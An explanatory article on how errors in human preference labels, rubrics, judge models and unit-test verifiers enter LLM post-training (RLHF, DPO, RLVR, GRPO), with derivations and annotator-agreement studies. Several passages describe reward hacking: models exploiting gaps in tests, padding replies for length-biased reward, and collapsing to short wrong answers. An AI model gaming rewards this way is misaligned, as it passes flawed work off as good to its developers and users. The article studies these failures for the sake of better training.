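# Noise in human feedback and where it enters training that mixes verifiable and subjective rewards

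## Two kinds of reward and the points where human judgement enters

Noise in human feedback means errors and inconsistencies in the judgements people supply to train language models. These judgements include sample replies, choices between two answers, marking criteria, and tests that code has to pass. Many developers now train a model on two kinds of reward. One comes from an automatic check of answers that are either right or wrong, such as the result of a sum. The other is a score for qualities like tone and helpfulness, which have no answer key. Human judgement shapes both kinds, though it enters the first at fewer points and less visibly.

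A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a model at this stage continuing a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. Post-training is the work that turns this predictor into an assistant.

### The training methods

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to reproduce those replies token by token. The model gets no signal at this stage that one reply is better than another.

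That comparison comes from preference labels. In a preference label, an annotator, paid or volunteer, records which of two replies to the same prompt is better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Annotators often use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle or an eight-point scale with no tie. Developers commonly reduce the eight-point answer to A or B before training, which discards how strongly the annotator preferred one reply.

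A reward model is a network that developers train on preference labels so that it gives any reply a numerical score. The usual version rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns two scores, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a person prefers reply A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

When two replies have equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the probability for the higher-scoring reply to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to every reply's score doesn't change them. A high score therefore means that people would probably choose the reply over the alternatives, which can be true of a wrong answer if the alternatives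 are worse.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes replies to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the starting model, because the score only approximates what people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample replies and ranked the model's outputs. About 13,000 prompts went into SFT, 33,000 into the reward model and 31,000 into the reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning prompts had no human labels, so the reward model replaced the contractors in judging replies that none of them had read.

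Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the language model on the labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It increases the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the starting model. A wrong label therefore affects the language model directly.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the same training loop as RLHF but replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program or model that checks a reply against a reference answer, a test or a proof. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) defines the reward as 1 if the reply equals the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests, which run a function on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. Lambert, who worked on the project that coined the name,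 recalls that the method was first going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". The later name covers more tasks, since many have no single true answer but do have a function that tests whether an answer is acceptable.

Skill at verifiable tasks does not transfer well to open-ended ones. Bhaskar and colleagues found that models trained with mathematics-focused RLVR scored lower than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of varied user requests. Developers therefore combine the two kinds of reward. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training, for instance, used verifiers for reasoning problems and reward models for general requests. Mixed training is reinforcement learning in which some rewards come from verifiers and others from reward models or judge models. A judge model is a language model prompted or trained to grade replies, often against a rubric, which is a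 written list of criteria applied one at a time. Subjective rewards are the scores that reward models and judge models give for qualities with no reference answer.

Both kinds of reward can pass through the same algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of replies, and each reply gets its reward r_i. The algorithm then works out an advantage, which decides whether that reply becomes more or less likely:

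A_i = (r_i − group average) / (group standard deviation)

If three of eight attempts at a coding task pass the tests, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Because GRPO compares attempts within the group, one wrongly marked reply also shifts the advantages of the other seven. Bhaskar and colleagues ran GRPO on about 7,500 everyday prompts, using scores from a preference-based reward model and no verifier.

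### An example: the login function

Suppose a user pastes in a function that checks passwords at login and asks for a fix because it crashes whenever a password contains an accented letter. Unit tests can check whether the repaired function accepts right passwords and rejects wrong ones, at least for the cases they cover. No test can settle whether the reply is clear and courteous, so developers rely on people's preferences. The reply may also be unsafe even if the code is correct, because a fix can return the right result every time and still write each password in plain text to a log file. Developers write a safety policy that defines whether this is acceptable, and annotators or judge models apply its rules to identify unsafe outputs.

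These qualities vary independently. A rude reply may contain a perfect fix, and a charming one may contain the logging line.

Two annotators who compare the same pair of replies may choose differently because of an error, an ambiguous task or a real difference of opinion, and the stored labels look the same in each case. In the case of an error, one annotator may have overlooked a logging line in the code and would change her label if someone pointed it out. The task is ambiguous if the instructions ask for the more helpful reply but don't say whether a long explanation counts as help. Annotators who read everything carefully and understand the task the same way can still disagree because one wants bare code and the other wants a walkthrough. Closer attention helps only with errors and better instructions help only with ambiguity, so neither settles a difference of opinion.

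### One training run, from prompts to release

The table follows a typical run in order. Actual recipes reorder, repeat or drop some of these steps.

| Point of entry | What people decide | Which reward it feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Which requests the model practises on, and which of them get a verifier | Both |
| Example replies | What a good reply looks like | Neither directly; they shape the model that both rewards go on to train |
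| Preference labels | Which of two replies is better | Subjective |
| Reference answers and unit tests | What counts as correct | Verifiable |
| Rubrics | Which qualities count | Mostly subjective |
| Labels that calibrate a judge model | Which grades the judge model should reproduce | Subjective; also verifiable where a model serves as verifier |
| User votes | Which reply a user liked | Subjective, or evaluation only |
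| Choice of checkpoint | Which saved version to release | Neither; it selects among the results of both |

Someone first has to choose the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write the earliest ones, because users of plain GPT-3 seldom submitted instructions, and later drew mainly on requests from OpenAI's Playground, with at most 200 per user. The choice affects the result, as Bhaskar and colleagues found when real user requests produced better chat performance than alternatives such as the UltraChat collection. The choice of prompts also determines which reward applies. If only unit tests score the login request, no reward in that run covers courtesy or the logging line.

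For RLVR, developers often filter prompts by difficulty too. Lambert describes a common practice in which the model tries each problem, say, 16 times, and developers keep the problems it solves in 20% to 80% of attempts. This filter depends on the verifier. It usefully removes problems whose answer keys are so wrong that no attempt matches them. But if a test wrongly fails half of all good replies, an easy problem looks suitably hard and stays in.

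The next point is the example replies, which contractors wrote by hand for InstructGPT but which later recipes take heavily from other models. If the examples often fix code without explaining the cause, the starting model learns to do the same, and so the replies that annotators compare often lack explanations too. Lambert says later training stages let a model recover from some noise in this data, so errors here probably do less harm than errors in a reward.

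Human judgement enters the subjective reward most directly through preference labels. A company that buys these labels agrees with the vendor on detailed written instructions, including corner cases and priorities. Lambert describes an example contract of roughly $500,000 with six weeks of deliveries, in which the buyer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones for poor quality. He also passes on a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether the same person should write the prompt and label the replies, given the risk of rewarding flattery. Ouyang and colleagues say their own labels reflect "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers.

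A single preference label also covers the whole reply. An annotator who cannot read the login code may choose the friendlier message, and the label will not show that correctness played no part. Conversely, a pair that looks like a human preference may record only the result of a correctness check. Lambert notes that developers can build such pairs automatically in mathematics, with a correct answer as the chosen reply and an incorrect one as the rejected reply.

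Human error enters the verifiable reward through reference answers and unit tests. Suppose somebody writes three tests for the login function: a right password without accents, a right password with accents, and a wrong password without accents. They don't think to test a wrong password with accents. A fix that catches the crash and lets the user in passes all three tests and earns the full reward of 1. This is a false positive, a bad reply that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a good reply that it rejects, for instance because a test requires the exact wording of an error message the user never specified. A tired annotator might miss a flaw in one reply and catch it in the next, but an error in the tests recurs on every attempt, and the model has thousands of attempts in which to find it.

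*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of small-scale RLVR, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. This is one engineer's experience on one or a few processors, but it shows that a programmed reward can diverge from the result it was meant to track. Developers may also have less protection when a verifier has a gap. According to Lambert, many teams that train reasoning models removed the penalty for straying from the starting model, partly because verifiable rewards had proved harder to over-optimise.

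Writing a rubric requires choosing criteria. One for the login request might ask whether the reply explains the crash, whether it avoids blaming the user, and whether the code keeps passwords out of the logs. A program could check the last of these, so a rubric may contain items that belong with the verifiable reward. The rest still need to be weighed against each other. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares two ways of choosing a plan to recover from harm that a computer-operating agent has caused. In one, a language model applies a rubric; in the other, people judge plans by the same rubric and a reward model learns from their choices. The two methods may weight the same criteria differently, because the weights come from the language model's pretraining in the first and from the annotators in the second.

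Judge models also need labels, for training or for checking. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes rubrics and another scores each reply separately, but both are trained on pairwise preference labels. The two models take turns training to match the human ordering. While the rubric writer is fixed, the judge is rewarded when it scores the preferred reply above the other reply's average score. A wrong label therefore trains both models to rank the worse reply higher.

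People need not supply these labels directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes them from another language model, which the researchers treat as the gold standard so that their controlled experiment has a fixed target. They then train smaller judge models with a reward for predicting that model's scores. They call this reward verifiable, which is technically accurate because a program can compare two numbers. However, the comparison only checks whether the output matches a stored score, and here that score is another model's subjective judgement.

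Users vote on replies during a trial or after release. Some products show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and others show two replies side by side, as does Arena, a public site for comparing models. According to Lambert, whether the votes are used for training or only for evaluation depends on the product. Lambert also reproduces a pair of ChatGPT replies so similar in content that it is hard to choose between them. The user with the login problem will probably click thumbs-up once the crash stops, and would not yet have seen any sign of the unguarded login or the logged passwords.

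Finally, someone chooses which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, to release. This step involves no reward, but the choice can favour a model that only looks better on the measure used. Ouyang and colleagues evaluated their models mainly with their contractors' ratings, then ran a preliminary test with annotators who had produced no training data. These new annotators preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original annotators did, which is some evidence that the model was not fitted only to the original annotators' tastes.

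Human and automatic evaluators can also differ in how often they find a clear winner. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority verdict of four judge models favoured a newly trained model over its starting version in 63.3% of comparisons and the starting version in 13.3%, leaving 23.3% without a winner. The majority verdict of human annotators favoured the new model in 50.7% and the starting version in 8.7%, leaving about 41% without a winner. The annotators were not experts and the test was small, so it cannot show which group judged more accurately. Small tests can also produce unreliable rankings. Verma reports an evaluation whose ranking changed when the test set grew from 36 samples to 500.

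## How label errors pass into the reward: the mathematics

Wrong labels do different kinds of damage depending on whether they fall at random or follow some feature of the replies. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines the difference for verifiers. Errors are random if the verifier is equally likely to misjudge every truly wrong reply, and equally likely to misjudge every truly right one, regardless of the prompt or the reply's content. They are systematic if the chance of a mistake depends on the content, for instance because a certain word triggers it. Random error rates stay constant through training, but systematic ones can change because the model can learn to write or avoid whatever triggers the errors. The same definitions work for preference labels, where random error means that every label has the same probability of being reversed.

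### Random flips in preference labels

With d for the gap between the scores of replies A and B, the Bradley–Terry formula reads:

P(A preferred) = s(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The function s is the logistic function. Now suppose that after the person has chosen, something reverses the stored label with probability e. (From here on, e always means this flip rate, and exp is the exponential function.) The data can show A as the winner in two ways. Either the person preferred A and the label survived, with probability (1 − e)s(d), or the person preferred B and the label flipped, with probability e(1 − s(d)). Together these give

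observed P = e + (1 − 2e)s(d)

When the true reward gap between two replies is 2, people prefer the better one 88% of the time. If 20% of labels flip, the better reply wins in 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.88 = 0.73 of the labels. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly will learn the gap that corresponds to 73%, which is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99.

| True gap | Better reply wins, no flips | Better reply wins, 20% flips | Fitted gap |
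|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 73% | 64% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

When the flip rate e is below 0.5, 1 − 2e is positive, so a larger true gap still produces a larger observed win rate and the replies stay in the same order. At e = 0.5 every observed win rate is 50%, and above 0.5 the order reverses. Large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones, because even a reply that everyone prefers wins only 1 − e of the stored labels. The gap fitted to a single pair's labels therefore cannot exceed ln((1 − e)/e), which is 1.39 when e = 0.2.

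This uneven shrinkage causes a further problem, because the gaps between scores have to add up. Suppose A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, so that A beats C by 4. With 20% flips, the labels for the three pairs imply gaps of 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, which no three scores can produce. If each pair has the same number of labels, the best fit is about 0.79, 0.79 and 1.58. The order is still right, but the gap between A and C now exceeds the single-pair ceiling, and the other two gaps are smaller than the labels imply.

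A language model trained on shrunken scores changes less than it should. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the formula for the best policy under the usual RLHF objective, in which β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by exp(gap/β). At β = 1, a gap of 2 multiplies the odds by 7.4, while a gap shrunk to 0.99 multiplies them by 2.7. Lowering β would fully make up for this only if every gap had shrunk by the same proportion.

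### Errors that follow a feature of the reply

Suppose instead that annotators lean towards longer replies, so that each extra 100 words makes a reply seem 0.5 points better. If A is m hundred words longer than B, then

P(A preferred) = s(d + 0.5m)

This is still a Bradley–Terry model, with scores equal to true quality plus 0.5 for every 100 words. A reward model that can represent length will therefore fit the labels best if it includes this length bonus, which cannot be identified as an error from the labels alone.

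If labelers favor length by 0.5 points per 100 words, a reply that is worse by 1 point but 300 words longer has an apparent lead of −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 and wins 62% of the labels. The standard error of the fitted gap is about 0.21 with 100 labels for this pair and about 0.02 with 10,000, so more data makes the estimate more precise but leaves it centered on 0.5 instead of the true gap of −1. Random flips at a rate below 50% cannot reverse the ranking in this way, because with enough labels the better reply keeps its majority. During reinforcement learning, the language model can then gain a whole point of reward by adding 200 words of padding.

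*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of training loss, for ratings of single replies. If an item's label is wrong with probability ρ, its expected loss is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against wrong ones. Even when ρ averages 10% across all items, it can be 60% for one class of them, and training on that class pushes mainly towards the wrong label.

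Length can also make a pair harder to judge without favouring either reply. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) let the flip rate depend on the average length of the two replies and on the size of the difference between them. Neither quantity changes if the replies swap places, so these errors give the longer reply no advantage, though they shrink the gaps more for long pairs than for short ones. "Length" in a list of suspected error sources could therefore refer to either effect, but only a bias towards one of the replies adds a length bonus to the reward.

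### A verifier with two error rates

A verifier can err in two directions, so it needs two rates. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong replies it accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct replies it rejects. A correct reply then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write this as a straight line:

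average reward = a + (1 − a − b) × true reward

GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the constant a. This leaves the true difference between correct and wrong replies, multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which statisticians call Youden's index.

Suppose the tests for the login function accept 10% of broken fixes and reject 20% of good ones, at random. Then J is 0.7. A good fix earns an average reward of 0.8 and a broken one 0.1. If half the model's attempts are good, the overall average is 0.45, so good fixes average 0.35 above it and broken ones 0.35 below. With a perfect verifier, each gap would be 0.5.

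Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, point out that J is the exact factor only if the algorithm does not divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, and noise changes the standard deviation too. In the same example, the difference between the average advantages of good and broken fixes falls from 2 to 1.41, about 70% of its clean value. It falls to 56% of its clean value if one attempt in ten is good, and to 47% if nine in ten are. Noise therefore weakens learning most on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

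At J = 0 the verifier accepts good and broken fixes equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about correctness. Individual updates still change the model, but they cancel out on average, so the model drifts. When J is below zero, the verifier accepts broken fixes more often than good ones, and training makes the model worse. A wrong answer key can cause this on a single problem. The verifier then rejects every correct reply (b = 1) and accepts the few wrong replies that match the key (say a = 0.05), so J = −0.05.

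Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for p, the share of the model's replies to a prompt that are wrong:

rate of change of p = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong replies die out or take over. Rad and colleagues conclude that when J is above zero, noise mainly changes the rate of learning and not the eventual outcome, which they call its "fate".

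The rate of learning can still matter a good deal. In their model, if the verifier has no false negatives, the share of wrong replies eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. With any false negatives, it falls in proportion to 1/t, so cutting it to a hundredth requires 100 times the training time instead of 10 times. Late in training nearly every reply is correct, so with clean rewards the standard deviation of the rewards is tiny and the rare wrong reply gets a very large negative advantage. False negatives keep the standard deviation from becoming that small.

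*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proves that when J is above zero, the model still improves on its starting version but settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would with clean rewards. This differs from the earlier result because the paper's objective includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, which the equation above leaves out. Noise weakens the learning signal, so the penalty balances it sooner. The size of the reduction depends on β, the weight of the penalty. For a prompt that the starting model solves half the time, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the paper's formula gives a final success rate of about 82% at β = 1 and above 99.9% at β = 0.1. With clean rewards, it gives practically 100% in both cases. The two results therefore nearly agree when the penalty is weak and the model is trained for long enough.

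Both assume random error. Cai and colleagues show that if this assumption fails, then among replies of the same true quality, the verdict may correlate with the direction in which an update would move the model. This covariance adds a bias that J does not capture.

Suppose 100 attempts at the login function include 40 good fixes, 50 that still crash, and 10 unguarded fixes, which let in wrong passwords with accented letters but still pass the tests. The tests accept all the good fixes and 10 of the 60 wrong attempts, so b = 0, a = 10/60 = 0.17 and J = 0.83, which looks good. Training removes the crashes, but the unguarded fixes earn the same reward as the good ones. If the two keep their four-to-one ratio, 20% of the model's fixes end up unguarded. The tests then accept every wrong reply the model writes, so a has risen to 1 and J has fallen to 0. If the same 17% false-positive rate had applied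 at random across all wrong attempts, training would have removed the unguarded fixes along with the crashes.

The ratio may also change during training. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, when two kinds of reply are equally rewarded, the more common one gradually crowds out the other. That would favour the good fixes here, but if training began with more unguarded fixes than good ones, the model could end up writing only unguarded fixes. The error rate at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to the outcome. Egashira and colleagues produced a complete collapse even though the false-positive rate was very low at first.

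### When the replies to a prompt are equally good

In mixed training, verifiable and subjective rewards behave differently when all the replies in a group are equally good. If all four fixes pass the tests, every advantage is zero, which does no harm.

A reward model hardly ever gives exact ties. Suppose it scores four equally good replies 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00, so that the differences are pure error. The mean is 2.00 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 3, 2, 1 and 2 would have given the same advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference, so any gap becomes +1 and −1. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found this amplification of small differences in image generators, where reward models give nearly identical scores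 to similar pictures, and calls it an "illusory advantage".

If the scoring errors are random, these updates point in different directions from one group to the next, so they waste training and add jitter but don't accumulate. A systematic error can accumulate even when it is small. For example, suppose a reward model adds 0.0001 per word and scores four equally good replies of 100, 120, 140 and 160 words. The longest reply scores only 0.006 more than the shortest, yet the advantages run from −1.34 to +1.34, and the longest reply gets the highest advantage in every such group. A bias this small would barely show up in a test of the reward model's accuracy. It has this effect only if nothing else separates the scores. If the scores also contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the longest reply's average advantage drops to about 0.03. The effect depends on the share of the spread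 within the group that comes from the bias.

The same rule explains what happens when developers add rewards on different scales. Suppose two login fixes pass the tests and two fail, and a reward model rates the four replies 4, 5, 9 and 6 out of 10, in that order:

| | Good fix | Good fix | Broken fix, charming | Broken fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward model | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
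| Advantage from the plain sum | −1.00 | −0.33 | +1.67 | −0.33 |
| Advantage if scores count for a tenth | +0.82 | +1.09 | −0.54 | −1.36 |

The reward model's scores vary far more than the verifier's, so they determine the outcome when the two are added without weights, and training favours the appealing but broken fix. Multiplying the reward model's scores by 0.1 before adding them ranks both good fixes above the broken one.

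That remedy has no effect in a group whose replies all pass or all fail. The verifier gives every reply the same amount, which subtracting the average removes. The standard deviation then shrinks tenfold along with the scores, so dividing by it restores their original size. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, proves a version of this for groups in which every attempt fails. As long as a small added reward accounts for nearly all the spread, its coefficient cancels out of the advantage. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, gives an example with a length penalty, in which a group of wrong answers has rewards between about −0.30 and −0.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.09. After normalization, the advantages span roughly ±1.4. In Yu's experiments, mostly single runs with one family of models, training kept favoring the shortest wrong answer until the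 model wrote answers only a few tokens long.

Often, every reply in a group gets the same verdict. In *PAPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on right-or-wrong rewards had zero advantage on about 40% of its samples early on and 69% by the end. If a reward model also scores those replies, it alone determines the updates from them. Its errors therefore gain influence as the model being trained gets better at the verifiable part of the work.

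Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. The scores of 2.01, 2.00, 1.99 and 2.00 give advantages of 0.01 at most. This keeps small errors small, but it does not correct for unequal scales, so the broken but charming fix would still score higher in the plain sum.

### Correcting for random flips

If the flip rate is known, the shrinkage in the fitted gaps can be undone. Chowdhury and colleagues do this for DPO by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Write L(A>B) for the ordinary loss when the label says that A won and L(B>A) for the loss when it says that B won. The aim is a corrected loss C whose average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label, whichever reply truly won:

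(1 − e) C(A>B) + e C(B>A) = L(A>B)

(1 − e) C(B>A) + e C(A>B) = L(B>A)

Multiply the upper equation by 1 − e and the lower one by e, then subtract. The terms in C(B>A) cancel, and the factor left in front of C(A>B) is (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e. So

C(A>B) = [(1 − e) L(A>B) − e L(B>A)] / (1 − 2e)

Training applies this formula to each observed label without knowing which ones flipped. Suppose A truly won, the language model being trained favours A by a gap of 2, and the flip rate e is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it has flipped. The corrected losses are −0.54 and 2.79. With 80% of labels right and 20% flipped, the corrected loss averages 0.13, which is the ordinary loss on the true label.

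The correction works only on average, and it increases the variance each label adds, because a right label and a flipped one now produce losses 3.33 apart instead of 2. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of policies and a starting model whose replies are varied enough, the error is at most proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and to one over the square root of the number of labels. Matching the noise-free guarantee takes about 2.8 times as many labels when 20% are flipped and 25 times as many when 40% are.

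An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses (1 − e) L(A>B) + e L(B>A), with a plus sign and no division. In expectation, this flips the labels a second time. For the pair with a true gap of 2, observed at 73%, it trains the model towards 64%, which is a gap of 0.56. This may keep a model from becoming overconfident, but it moves the fitted gap further from the true one.

Cai and colleagues apply the same inversion to verifiers and replace each reward r with (r − a)/(1 − a − b). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.14, so correct replies average 1 and wrong replies average 0. However, ordinary GRPO cancels this correction when it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which leaves the advantages the same as without the correction. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the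 group's standard deviation.

The derivation of robust DPO assumes that the flip rate is known and is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues say that in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. If the errors are systematic, the correction can make them worse. The long, inferior reply from the earlier example won 62% of labels because of its length. With the flip rate e set to 0.2, robust DPO assumes that random flips lowered this figure from 70%, and it increases the reply's false lead from 0.5 to 0.87.

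### What the equations leave open

When A wins 73% of the labels for a pair, several explanations fit equally well. The true gap may be 2 with 20% of labels flipped, or 0.99 with none flipped. Or there may be no errors, with 73% of people firmly preferring A and the rest firmly preferring B. Comparing several linked pairs helps a little, since random flips produce score gaps that don't add up across pairs, as with A, B and C above. But a mixture of people with different tastes can have the same effect.

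Estimates of the flip rate differ enough to change the correction substantially. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on two datasets of human judgements. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer and 47.8% of SHP. If those shares were the flip rates e, the factor 1/(1 − 2e) would be 1.08 for HelpSteer and about 22 for SHP. But they may not be flip rates, because a flagged label may be a hard case or an unpopular opinion rather than a mistake.

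Xu and colleagues estimate a separate flip rate for each pair of replies during training instead of using a single rate. Their proof that the estimates converge assumes that the model already predicts people's true preferences accurately, an assumption that noisy labels put in doubt. The flip rates also depend only on features that stay the same when the two replies are swapped, so the method cannot directly represent a preference for the longer reply.

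Averages can also hide patterns in verifiers' errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) puts real but weak test suites well above J = 0, where the theory predicts that wrong solutions won't multiply, and the results of its training runs matched that prediction. Still, in one run, close to half of the reward that those tests wrongly gave went to solutions with real bugs, concentrated on particular tasks. Finding such patterns requires inspecting individual verdicts or, for human labels, collecting evidence that a stored preference doesn't contain, such as a second answer from the same annotator or the reasons behind the first.

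## Studies of annotators: error, instability and real disagreement

The simplest way to check preference labels is to have two people label the same pair of replies. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) found lower agreement, 62.7%, when they compared one annotator's choices on 500 pairs with the majority choice of three others. They counted a pair as half an agreement if only one side called it a tie. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, cites agreement of about 63% between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Wu's own participants matched the dataset's stored labels only 56% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

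Low agreement can come from ties rather than from people contradicting each other. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) had two groups, trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public, compare 209 pairs of replies. Each group could choose either reply or call a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. With ties set aside, agreement was 77% and opposite verdicts were 6.5%. These don't add up to 100%, so some ties evidently remained.

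Yan and colleagues also report that GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators 64% of the time, which they present as a drop from 70%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the team chose the 85 pairs GPT-4 judged mainly from those on which the two human groups had disagreed. On these hard pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the trained annotators more often than with the public ones (44%).

An agreement rate can't show why people disagree. The table gives three imaginary sets of labels that all produce the same rate between annotators.

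| What lies behind the labels | Two annotators agree | An annotator repeats her own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same preference, but each label has a 20% chance of being wrong | 68% | 68% |
| Nobody makes mistakes, but on every pair 80% of people firmly prefer one reply and 20% the other | 68% | 100% |
| Everyone agrees on 36% of pairs and picks at random on the rest | 68% | 68% |

Asking the same people again would identify firm differences of opinion. Distinguishing uniform errors from random picking requires many annotators per pair, because random picking would leave some pairs with perfect agreement and others evenly split. A mistake that nearly everyone makes is harder to find because it raises the agreement rate.

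### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines why annotators disagreed about some pairs of replies. It uses two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each reply from 1 to 5. The paper counts a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which reply was better, unless all of them called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

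They sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Categories, with shares of diverging pairs in MultiPref / HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | The prompt has more than one valid reading (20% / 22%) | A user asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply describes the server and the other imitates its command prompt. |
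| Response style | Verbosity (38% / 44%), format (20% / 32%), aesthetic taste (14% / 22%), complexity (10% / 10%) | A user asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace. One reply has 356 words and the other 53. |
| Refusals | Safety (16% / 0%), capabilities (4% / 4%), complying versus refusing (5% / 4%), one refusal versus another (20% / 0%) | A user types "Three x 9 minus s3v3n". One reply declines to evaluate it and the other offers an interpretation. |
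| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and errors (14% / 24%) | A user asks how to find a generator of a multiplicative group. A reply offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. |

The "errors" class covers pairs with mistakes in the replies. Annotators disagree on these pairs because some miss the mistake or because they differ about how much it matters.

Zhang and colleagues find that factors such as verbosity, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than their evidence for the influence of those factors, because they judged what could explain each disagreement. Two replies nearly always differ in length or format, so taste could usually explain a disagreement even if one annotator was careless.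 A retest would show whether the annotators stood by their choices.

The classification is also rough. The categories came from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three authors then independently coded 50 new pairs from each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The test was strict because the full set of causes had to match. Even with a sample of 100, a share of 24% is uncertain by about eight points either way.

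### Asking the same person again

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of replies to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored details about the participant. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called their preferred reply "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

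If each person has a fixed preference and makes independent errors on each occasion, the repeat rates imply that about 15% of the strong labels and 29% of the slight ones are wrong, counting a switch to "about the same" as an error. A correction that uses a single flip rate would therefore overcorrect strong preferences and undercorrect slight ones. But the sample is so small that, for the slight preferences, a true repeat rate anywhere from about 40% to 75% would fit the data.

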